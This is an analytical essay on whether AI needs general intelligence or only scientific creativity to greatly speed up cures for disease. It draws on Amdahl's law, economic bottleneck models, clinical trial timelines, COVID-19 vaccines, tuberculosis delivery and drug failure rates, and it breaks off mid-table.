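# Does a radical speedup in curing illness require general intelligence, or only scientific and technological creativity?

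## What the question asks and the terms it turns on

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to bring cures for disease far sooner than medicine would find them without it. It is much less clear what kind of AI this would require. Some think it requires general intelligence, meaning competence across nearly every kind of mental work, from chemistry to running a team. Others think scientific and technological creativity is enough, and people can do the other work.

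The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, mainly because he thinks a shortage of talent limits the rate of big discoveries. He imagines a "virtual biologist" rather than a data-analysis tool. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new methods.

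Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, takes the other side in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025). In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that powerful tools in the hands of existing researchers would give humanity almost everything it wants from AI. He calls these tools Tool AI, and says they stay under human control because they do not combine all three of high capability, generality and autonomy. He concedes that curing all diseases would then take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

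Aguirre and Amodei disagree less than they appear to. Aguirre grants that the tools would be slower, and Amodei never argues that only his virtual biologist could find cures. They differ over how much slower the tools would be and whether the delay is acceptable. A third view is that both men overrate intelligence. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky, Aguirre's colleague, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold cures back more than a lack of intelligence does.

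### What counts as a radical speedup, and as a cure

A radical speedup is progress against disease at about ten times the present pace. The factor comes from Amodei's figures of 50 years of progress in 5 years, or 100 in 10. "About ten" is loose, because 50 years in 10 would be a factor of 5 and 100 years in 5 would be a factor of 20. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, since experiments take time however clever the experimenter. His forecast period begins only once the AI exists, so a person can accept the forecast and still think that such AI is far off.

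What Amodei expects to rise tenfold, strictly, is the rate of major discoveries in biology, and he expects medicine to follow. Progress against disease is a different quantity, and it comes in several kinds:

- A cure ends the disease, and the patient can stop treatment.
- Control leaves the disease in place but holds it down, as insulin does for diabetes.
- Prevention means that the person never falls ill, as with a vaccine.

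Forecasts tend to mix prevention with treatment. Niko McCarty's summary of Amodei's predictions, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, includes both preventing and treating infectious and inherited diseases, and adds that most cancers would disappear. Even "cure" is ambiguous for cancer. Epidemiologists speak of a statistical cure when, after five years, former patients are indistinguishable from the rest of the population. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) points out in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that, by that standard, catching tumours earlier would go a long way towards curing cancer without any new drug.

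Demsas also finds that AI executives mean different things by the phrase. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools that speed up drug discovery. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help get a personalised vaccine made for his dog. On her reading, Amodei relies on AI that builds better AI until it can solve everything. That description fits his essay poorly. He thinks AI probably will improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit the speed of progress.

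### General intelligence and scientific creativity

General intelligence is competence across nearly all cognitive tasks, including social and practical ones, and the ability to learn new tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general intelligence at or above human level. Authors set that level very differently, and the difference matters a lot for medicine.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on cognitive tests like those psychologists give people. Very few well-educated adults could find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, so an AI could meet this definition and still contribute no new ideas to medicine. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that does essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level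 of top experts and can also learn new skills. No human can do that, and he likens such an AI to a large collection of top experts combined. By definition, it could do all the thinking in medical research, so the only open question is whether an AI that falls short of this definition could too.

Some researchers object to this vocabulary. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This view has some merit, because if specialists made most medical advances, their success is not evidence that medicine needs generality. But a specialist in immunology also reads, argues, plans, hires and raises money, and those abilities may have mattered as much as the immunology.

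Scientific and technological creativity is the ability to produce new and workable explanations, methods and devices in science and engineering, regardless of what else the thinker can do. This definition excludes a program that lists a billion random molecules, because hardly any of them would be workable, and a careful technician whose workable results are not new. It includes methods as well as explanations. In one of Amodei's examples, biologists had known about CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes.

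Amodei's terms fall on both sides of the distinction between general intelligence and scientific and technological creativity. He uses "intelligence" to mean a general problem-solving capability that includes creativity, reasoning, learning and planning. But he dislikes the term AGI and offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as a name for what he means.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

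Arguments about AGI often conflate three properties of an AI system that can vary separately. *Position*, Google DeepMind's paper on "levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades all three. One is capability ("performance" in the paper), which is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Another is generality, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen threshold of performance.

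Whether a system is general therefore depends on the level of performance required. As that level rises, the set of tasks the system can perform well enough shrinks or stays the same. The same model may be general at the level of an average adult and narrow at the level of a leading immunologist.

Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide it into six levels, from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They treat a system's power to affect the world as a separate property. A model that can act only through people has less of this power than the same model connected to laboratory robots. So a laboratory can change what an AI contributes to research without changing its intelligence.

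Authors disagree about whether autonomy belongs in the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave it out, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes their autonomy scale as a separate dimension of how people and systems interact. Aguirre includes it. His *Executive summary* expands AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves the name for systems that are high in all three. A system that answers any question in any field as well as the best expert, but never acts on its own, could be AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition. Aguirre would class it as a passive "oracle", which he would allow, though with great care over the most capable ones. Leaving autonomy out is more useful for the medical question, because one can then ask separately whether research needs a more general system and whether it needs one that works unsupervised.

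Four kinds of system recur in the debate:

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold | Superhuman at its one task | Narrow | Almost none: a scientist enters a protein's sequence and gets back its shape |
| Broad model that only answers questions | Uneven, from average adult to expert | Wide | Very little: people pick the questions and act on the answers |
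| Expert in all of science and nothing else | Top expert in every science and branch of engineering | Broad, but only within science | Could be low or high |
| Full AGI in Aguirre's sense | Top expert or better at nearly everything | Nearly complete | Full |

The science-only expert fits poorly into a scheme with only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues on this point and proposed five degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle a diverse set of complex tasks across several domains. The science-only expert would roughly fit there, if one can be built. In early 2025, the closest example on Aguirre's list was OpenAI's o3 model with added tools, which he thought was possibly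 expert-level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. But o3 was a general-purpose language model with uneven strengths that had not been restricted to science. Aguirre listed no examples of full AGI.

Amodei's "powerful AI", which he defined again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is close to full AGI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works alone on tasks that last days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people, order materials and control laboratory equipment. It can also write extremely good novels. Cancer research presumably doesn't need that ability. Directing people and ordering materials are more likely to be needed, though neither is a form of scientific creativity.

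The definition also includes millions of copies running at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million fast copies of a merely good scientist might speed up research a great deal, and the speedup would then come from the number of copies, not from generality and perhaps not even from unusual creativity. The forecast describes what all these features would do together, so it is not evidence that medicine needs every one of them.

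### Three senses of "requires"

"A radical speedup requires general intelligence" can mean at least three things:

1. Strict need: nothing less could do it, however long people waited.
2. Need for time's sake: something less could do it, but later.
3. Need as a matter of route: something less could do it, but general systems are the cheaper or likelier way to get there.

A new drug that halts Alzheimer's disease almost certainly does not require general AI, in the strict sense of "require". Amodei counts the existing Alzheimer's drugs among those that barely work or work ambiguously. But researchers have found very effective drugs for other diseases without general AI, and nothing known about Alzheimer's rules out human scientists finding one with good specialised tools.

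If "require" refers to time, the answer could easily be yes. If scientists with tools would develop a drug twenty years later than a general system would, it could come too late for someone who falls ill this year. Aguirre concedes that doing without general systems has a drawback in this sense.

Whether general or specialized AI is the route to faster cures depends on money and engineering. A company might find it cheaper to use an existing general model to work on Alzheimer's than to build a scientific specialist. The general model might also build the specialist. Amodei's first suggestion for what AI-enabled science could produce is better computational tools like AlphaFold, with a general system speeding up their development. In that case a narrow model would design the drug, but a general one would have made that narrow model possible, or at least available sooner.

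Whether a speedup requires general intelligence is also a different question from whether a cure does, because a speedup concerns how quickly cures arrive. Suppose that tools tripled the pace of medicine and only general systems could raise it tenfold. Then no cure would strictly require general intelligence, but the radical speedup would. Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists about tools and optimists about AGI may arise because one side is talking about cures and the other about the speedup.

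### From idea to treated patient

Which ability medicine lacks depends on which step is slow. A new Alzheimer's drug would pass through roughly these:

1. Finding a cause. Researchers work out what goes wrong in the brain, and which of the many changes they see are driving the disease and which merely accompany it.
2. Choosing a target. They pick a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose behaviour a drug might change for the better.
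3. Making a candidate. Chemists or biologists design a substance that acts on the target, reaches the brain and does little else.
4. Laboratory and animal tests. The team tries the candidate on cells and then on animals. How well such results forecast results in patients is their predictive validity.
5. Trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a few people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 confirms the benefit in large groups.
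6. Approval. A regulator weighs the evidence and decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.
7. Manufacture. A company makes the drug in quantity, to the same standard every time.
8. Delivery. Doctors diagnose the right patients, someone pays, and the patients take the drug.

Real projects do not always follow this order. Doctors have sometimes had a working treatment long before anyone understood the cause, and researchers may have to reconsider their choice of target after a failed trial.

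A tool can be very good at one step and nearly useless at the one before. The news outlet Transformer argues that even if AlphaFold could predict the structure of every protein in existence, researchers would not be much closer to understanding why some of them trigger the spread of a tumour. Success at one step also does not guarantee success at the next. Demsas lists two proteins, c-Myc and p53, that cancer researchers have long recognised as targets but have so far failed to hit with a drug.

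The later steps also involve largely social and practical tasks, such as recruiting volunteers, running hospital sites, answering a regulator and persuading an insurer to pay. A system expert only in science would leave these to people. At any moment one step is likely to be the bottleneck that limits the whole process, so speeding up the others gains little. For hepatitis C, the bottleneck is now delivery. Antiviral drugs cure nearly everyone who takes them, but about two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to figures Demsas collects.

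## How much faster cures would come if only the ideas came faster

If an AI could instantly supply a good idea for a drug, patients would still have to wait while companies tested the drug, regulators reviewed it and factories made it. How much sooner they got it would depend on how much of the total wait comes from a shortage of ideas.

### How long each step takes

The search for a disease's cause has no typical length. For Alzheimer's it has already lasted decades. Once researchers have chosen a target, the timing is easier to predict. In 2010 a team at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical times for a drug that makes it all the way to market:

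| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| From target to a finished candidate | 4.5 years |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year |
| Phase 1 trial | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 trial | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 trial | 2.5 years |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years |

These averages are old, and individual drugs vary widely, but the proportions are still informative. Trials and review take 8 of the 13.5 years.

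Much of this time is spent waiting for biological processes. Amodei, who used to work in biology, writes that cell cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, and animal experiments months or more. Experiments in people often take years, or decades to measure long-term outcomes.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, which they call Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of the total time that some improvement affects, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole process then speeds up by

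S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the fraction of the original time that the improvement does not affect, and the affected fraction, p, shrinks to p/s.

Suppose a drug takes about 12 years to develop, with 5 years before trials and 7 for trials and review. If AI did the work before trials ten times faster, that work would take six months and the whole process 7.5 years, a speedup of 1.6. If AI did that work instantly, the process would still take 7 years, a speedup of about 1.7 that saves only another six months.

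A tenfold speedup would cut the whole path to 1.2 years. Even if ideas came instantly, trials and review would have to shrink from 7 years to 1.2, nearly a factor of six.

The speedup depends a lot on when we start counting. Suppose scientists would otherwise need another 20 years to work out what causes Alzheimer's. A cure would then take 32 years, and instant ideas would cut that to 7, a speedup of about 4.6. So for diseases that nobody understands, instant ideas would speed up cures far more than in the 12-year example, though still by less than a factor of ten.

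The calculation also assumes the 7 years are the same for every drug. A much better drug might need a much shorter trial, and a good part of Amodei's case depends on that possibility.

### The economists' version

Economists have arrived at nearly the same formula by thinking about production. In their "weak links" models, output depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the worst-performing tasks limit the total. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because one seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person working there is not 100 million times more productive.

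The key number in these models is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Suppose the elasticity is one half, a share p of the tasks runs s times faster, and the rest run at their old speed. Total output then rises by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s), the same formula as Amdahl's law. The two match because both are weighted harmonic means of the task speeds, a kind of average in which small values dominate.

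Economists' estimates are also close to one half. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses it as the baseline for the American economy and cites surveys whose median estimates are around that value. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and uses a value equivalent to one half for the median field. Those estimates come from differences among the people on research teams, so applying them to AI requires some extrapolation.

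Benjamin Jones applies this to research, assuming that about a third of research spending goes on things other than people's labour. If machines became infinitely good at every task they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 for the same share, but the laboratory would also no longer need to spend anything on the machine tasks. It could move that money to the human tasks, raising spending on them by half and multiplying the gain by another 1.5. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, with microscopes, buildings and materials making up the rest, even infinite intelligence would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

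This model suits a whole field better than a single drug because money can move between tasks. A laboratory can spend its savings on more technicians, but it can't use them to shorten a five-year follow-up.

On Jones's assumptions, a tenfold speedup would require AI to take over at least about half of the research tasks people do now, however capable it was. If it took over 60%, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are today. At 80%, they would need to be only ten times as productive.

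An AI that only had wonderful ideas would therefore fall well short of a tenfold speedup, while a less impressive one that could take over most of the work might reach it. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks progress in drug development, where experiments are a large share of the tasks, may accelerate only modestly even with superintelligence. It doesn't follow that a single system must do most of the work, or that it must be competent outside research.

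Not everyone accepts the gloomy reading of these models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor, also predicts that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones expects. Both disputes concern the whole economy, but the gains in medicine likewise depend on how long the bottlenecks last.

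### The wait for one cure and the number of cures

A field can produce more cures a year without producing any particular cure sooner. If companies ran ten times as many drug projects side by side, ten times as many drugs would eventually come out each year, but each would still take as long to develop as before.

Amodei relies heavily on parallel work. He thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. He accepts an unavoidable delay while experiments run, but assumes "massive parallelism" as well.

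The delay still matters if the forecast covers only a few years. Suppose AI supplies ideas instantly and multiplies the number of drugs entering trials each year by ten. If trials and review took 7 years, only drugs already in the pipeline would come out during that time, at the old rate. After 5 years, medicine would have made 5 years of progress. After 10 years, it would have made 37, because seven years at the old rate would be followed by three at ten times that rate. If trials and review took 1 year, the totals would be 41 years of progress after 5 years and 91 after 10.

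Amodei's figures are close to the one-year case. He suggests that each drug would take about a year from end to end, and that "a few tries" would be needed. So his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years depends on much shorter trials as well as more ideas, at least if progress means treatments that patients can get.

Parallel projects also compete for limited numbers of patients and trained hospital staff, and for limited company funding. If 5,000 people develop a disease each year and one in ten joins a trial, there are enough volunteers for only one 500-person trial a year, even if a hundred new candidate treatments are ready to test. More ideas would then lengthen the queue for trials unless each trial needed fewer people or more patients took part.

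### Whether intelligence can get round the delays

Amodei expects these obstacles to be serious at first. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
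- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

He claims that intelligence increasingly "routes around" the other factors, though some never fully disappear. For example, an AI might invent laboratory methods for learning what researchers can now learn only from live animals, or build instruments that collect the missing data. It might also improve the trial system, or help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

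He thinks much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. Statistical theory supports this, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. A drug with four times the effect needs about one-sixteenth as many patients. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 400 people in each group to detect a small effect reliably, but only about 25 to detect a large one. A scientific advance that produced a much better drug would therefore also shorten the organisational work of recruiting patients.

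A larger effect doesn't always shorten the follow-up, though. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds, researchers have to wait until some of the untreated volunteers fall ill, however good the drug is.

In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's main objection is that medical treatments take a long time to evaluate. Language models improved quickly partly because people could judge their answers at once, whereas a treatment's side effects may appear years later, and there are thousands of possible ones to look for. Miller also thinks the data for an accurate model of human physiology barely exists, and guesses that researchers have about 0.01% of what they would need to cure ageing.

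A commenter who disagreed with Miller proposed several faster sources of feedback, including tissue on chips, short-lived worms, and zebrafish that can develop cancer within 2 to 4 weeks. Miller replied that such proposals pile assumption on assumption. A quick result in a fish is useful only if it predicts what will happen in a person, and checking that requires results from people. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, another commenter makes the opposite objection to Amodei, asking how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or circumvented.

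Miller is right about ageing, and about any treatment whose benefits or harms take years to appear. He overreaches when he says there is no way to rush trials. For some diseases, a treatment's effects appear within weeks, and researchers have greatly shortened trials in recent history.

### What shortened the wait for COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design of their Covid-19 vaccine about three days after scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of those eleven months.

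That design was so quick because most of the creative scientific work it depended on was done before the pandemic. Researchers had spent decades learning to use messenger RNA, and years working out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize.

Once the vaccines had been designed, most of the time saved came from organisation and money. Companies started later trial phases before earlier ones had finished. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete file. Tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus spread so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and control groups.

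A commenter on the essay *The costs of caution* argues that the number of researchers is often not the bottleneck, citing a vaccine that took hardly any time to invent but years to reach people. The reply was that medicine could still jump ahead by a century despite such delays. Both can be right, because the commenter is describing the wait for one product and the reply is about how far medicine advances overall.

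Amodei thinks the COVID vaccine's approval, which he puts at 9 months, arguably should have taken about 2. More intelligence alone would not have been enough, because the FDA wanted a median of two months' safety follow-up after the final dose, and Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart. To finish in two months, regulators would have had to accept less evidence, or a different kind, such as trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Whether they should have is partly a judgement about risk, and someone would have had to persuade them and the public.

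The vaccines were also an unusually easy case. In their main trials, the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic infections, and the outcome appeared within weeks. If a drug slows Alzheimer's only slightly, the effect is harder to detect and takes longer to appear.

### Faster trials without a pandemic

Some methods that shorten trials also work in ordinary times. In an adaptive trial, the organisers set rules in advance that let them change the trial as results arrive, such as by dropping a treatment that isn't working or adding a new one. Several treatments can share one comparison group, so fewer patients go without a promising drug.

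Britain's RECOVERY trial began enrolling hospital patients with COVID-19 in March 2020. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap, decades-old steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. The trial required good statistics, a very simple procedure, and more than 170 hospitals willing to follow it, but no new molecule.

Substitute endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, can save even more time. For example, doctors can measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood within weeks, whereas waiting for illness or death could take years. Once researchers had shown that lowering the virus level predicted better health, they could test new HIV drugs much faster.

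Judging a drug by a poor substitute for the outcome that matters can do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Alzheimer's research has had a milder version of this problem. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although the evidence that it slowed their decline was disputed. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024.

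This is why Amodei asks for biomarkers of ageing that are not "Goodhart-able", meaning that a drug can't improve the marker without improving health. Finding such a marker is scientific work and might take an original idea. Checking it takes at least some studies that wait for the real outcome, but once researchers have checked a marker for a disease, every later trial for that disease can use it. This is the best example of how intelligence can reduce the time spent waiting for the body to change, and it takes scientific creativity much more than social skill.

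Regulators are also trying to shorten their reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut its review of selected drugs from roughly 10 to 12 months to 1 or 2. Cutting ten months from a 12-year path speeds it up by a factor of only about 1.07. Changing what evidence a regulator requires saves more time. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for his mutation and made in about six months. They could move that fast because the FDA allowed them to treat one dying child without a conventional trial. FDA leaders later proposed a pathway for similar bespoke treatments. The pathway suits rare diseases with a known genetic cause, but wouldn't help much with a pill for millions of people with unexplained memory loss.

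Most of the waits have both a scientific remedy and a social one:

| Wait | What scientific ability could do | What social and organisational ability could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a cause and a target | Invent better measurements and explanations | Fund promising ideas that most experts ignore |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Build models that forecast results in patients | Share data and equipment between laboratories |
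| Recruiting patients | Design stronger drugs, so that trials need fewer people | Find volunteers, win their trust, open and manage sites |
| Following patients up | Validate biomarkers and improve trial statistics | Agree with regulators on which measurements count |
| Review | Produce clearer evidence | Persuade regulators, submit data early, change the rules |
| Manufacture | Design products that are easier to make | Raise money and build factories before results arrive |
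| Delivery | Invent simpler tests and shorter treatments | Find patients, pay for care, help people finish treatment |

An AI with scientific creativity and no social skill could therefore shorten several waits that look organisational, mainly by making the evidence stronger or quicker to gather. The work in the right-hand column would still go at the pace of whoever did it, and that work makes up most of recruitment, financing and delivery. Even Javorsky, who doubts that intelligence is what cancer research lacks, sees a role for AI in running trials and cutting medical bureaucracy, according to the Future of Life Institute.

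### Tuberculosis after the cure

Amodei is fairly optimistic about delivery. He writes that biomedical inventions have an unusually good record of reaching people once developed. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, is more pessimistic about innovation in general and argues that ideas from AI would still meet barriers to implementation. Tuberculosis (TB), which drugs have been able to cure for more than 70 years, gives some support to both views.

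Tuberculosis (TB) treatment has saved an estimated 86 million lives since 2000, according to figures from the latest World Health Organization (WHO) survey, reported in Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). But about 10.6 million people still fell ill with TB in 2025, and it killed 1.1 million, more than any other single infectious agent.

Most of the shortfall comes before treatment starts. Health services diagnosed and reported only 8.4 million of the 10.6 million TB cases, or 79%. Treatment succeeds in 88% of the patients who get it, according to the previous year's survey, reported in UN News' *TB cases fall for first time since pandemic* (2025). If that rate applied to everyone diagnosed, about 70% of the people who fell ill would be treated successfully. A perfect new drug given to the same patients would raise this to 79%, while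 finding and treating everyone with the existing drugs would raise it to 88%. The estimate is rough, because some people missing from the official count do get treatment and some people with a diagnosis never start it, but it suggests that finding patients would help about twice as much as perfecting the drug.

The treatment gap is wider for drug-resistant TB. Of an estimated 370,000 people who developed resistance to rifampicin, one of the main TB drugs, only 42% were treated. A lack of money is part of the reason. Low- and middle-income countries had $6.6 billion for TB services in 2025, against a global target of $22 billion a year by 2027, according to allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026).

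India, which has about a quarter of the world's TB cases, has been trying to find patients who never come to a clinic. A national survey found that nearly half of people with TB there have no symptoms. Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026) describes how the government sent out handheld X-ray machines with AI software, expanded molecular testing and gave patients nutritional support. The campaign screened more than 280 million people between December 2024 and March 2026 and recorded over 3.9 million with TB, nearly 1.3 million of them without symptoms. This required taking the scanners and tests to hundreds of millions of people, as well as inventing them.

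Better delivery of today's medicines would not end tuberculosis either. The targets for 2035 are to cut the rate of new cases by 90% and deaths by 95% from 2015 levels. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) says countries can't reach them without substantial technological breakthroughs, such as a new vaccine in widespread use.

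## Why most candidate treatments fail, and what better judgement would need

The 13.5-year timetable applies to drugs that reach the market. Most candidates never do, and testing them takes up patients, staff and money that could have gone to better ones. Choosing better candidates would therefore speed up medicine even if trials took as long as they do now.

### How many candidates fail, and why

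The American trade group BIO tracked how candidates fared in trials between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Share that pass | Left out of 100 that enter phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 52 |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 9 |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 8 |

Phase 2 removes the largest share of candidates, and it is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. The counts in Minikel, Painter and colleagues' *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) show a similar pattern in another database. There, 55% of the programmes that entered phase 1 reached phase 2, and 30% of those reached phase 3, though some were still running. Cancer drugs do worse, with a chance below 5% of getting through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review.

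Candidate treatments are no more likely to succeed than they were in the 1960s. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) pooled 25 publications in *Need for NAMs* and found that about 90% of candidates failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s, with data ending in 2017. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug didn't work well enough, harmed people or wasn't absorbed or processed properly by the body. The rest failed for commercial or unstated reasons. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing, so their view that animal tests are largely to blame calls for some caution, but their failure rates agree with other counts.

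Companies have plenty of candidate treatments. The data firm Citeline counted 23,875 drugs in development in 2025, four times as many as in 2001, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. The number fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because Citeline changed how it collects data.

If companies had perfect judgement and could replace the 92 in every 100 candidates that fail with ones that succeed, the same number entering trials would yield more than 12 times as many drugs. But all 100 would then need phase 3 trials, and only 15 do now. If the capacity for phase 3 trials stayed fixed, approvals would only about double. The real gain would probably fall in between, because companies could move the money they now spend on failed early trials to phase 3.

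### Eroom's law

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues described a trend they named Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips). Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, falling about a hundredfold in total.

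Research tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, recall that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s. The 2012 paper proposed four reasons why so little of this reached patients:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to beat all the good old ones, which become very cheap when their patents expire.
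- The cautious regulator. Each drug scandal tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again.
- Throwing money at it. Companies had earned high returns for decades, so they met problems by adding staff and budget.
- Too much faith in brute force. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening of compounds would improve the odds in patients.

Scannell told Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still thinks this list is broadly right. He would no longer attribute the caution to regulators alone, though, since they reflect what society expects.

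In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell argues that it is still fairly easy to propose treatments for diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, but researchers lack laboratory models that can predict which proposals will work. He thinks good models fall out of use because they succeed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted results in people well, so they led to excellent drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, and research has moved on to diseases with bad models. Scannell dislikes the popular alternative explanation, that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit, because people who offer it seldom say what the fruit is.

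The decline in the number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number has since "bumped around flat". Regulators now approve roughly twice as many drugs a year as the earlier 20 to 30, but the average new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies work more on rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) also finds that efficiency has stabilised but the industry's difficulties continue.

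Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Expected returns have recovered to 7.0%, but they would be 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, so this one class makes the industry as a whole look healthier than it is.

### Why a small gain in judgement is worth so much

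Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a series of decisions. In their model, every candidate has a score on some test, such as its effect in mice, and a value in patients. Across candidates, both follow a bell curve. Predictive validity is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as results in patients would, and at 0 it is useless. Scannell and Bosley count anything that ranks candidates as a test, including an expert chemist's gut feelings, so an AI's opinion would count too.

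A simplified version shows the main result. Measure Y and R in standard deviations from the average, so that a candidate's expected value in patients is ρ times its score. If a company tests N candidates and picks the top scorer, the expected value of its pick is

E[R] = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

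| Correlation | Candidates tested | Expected value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.94 |

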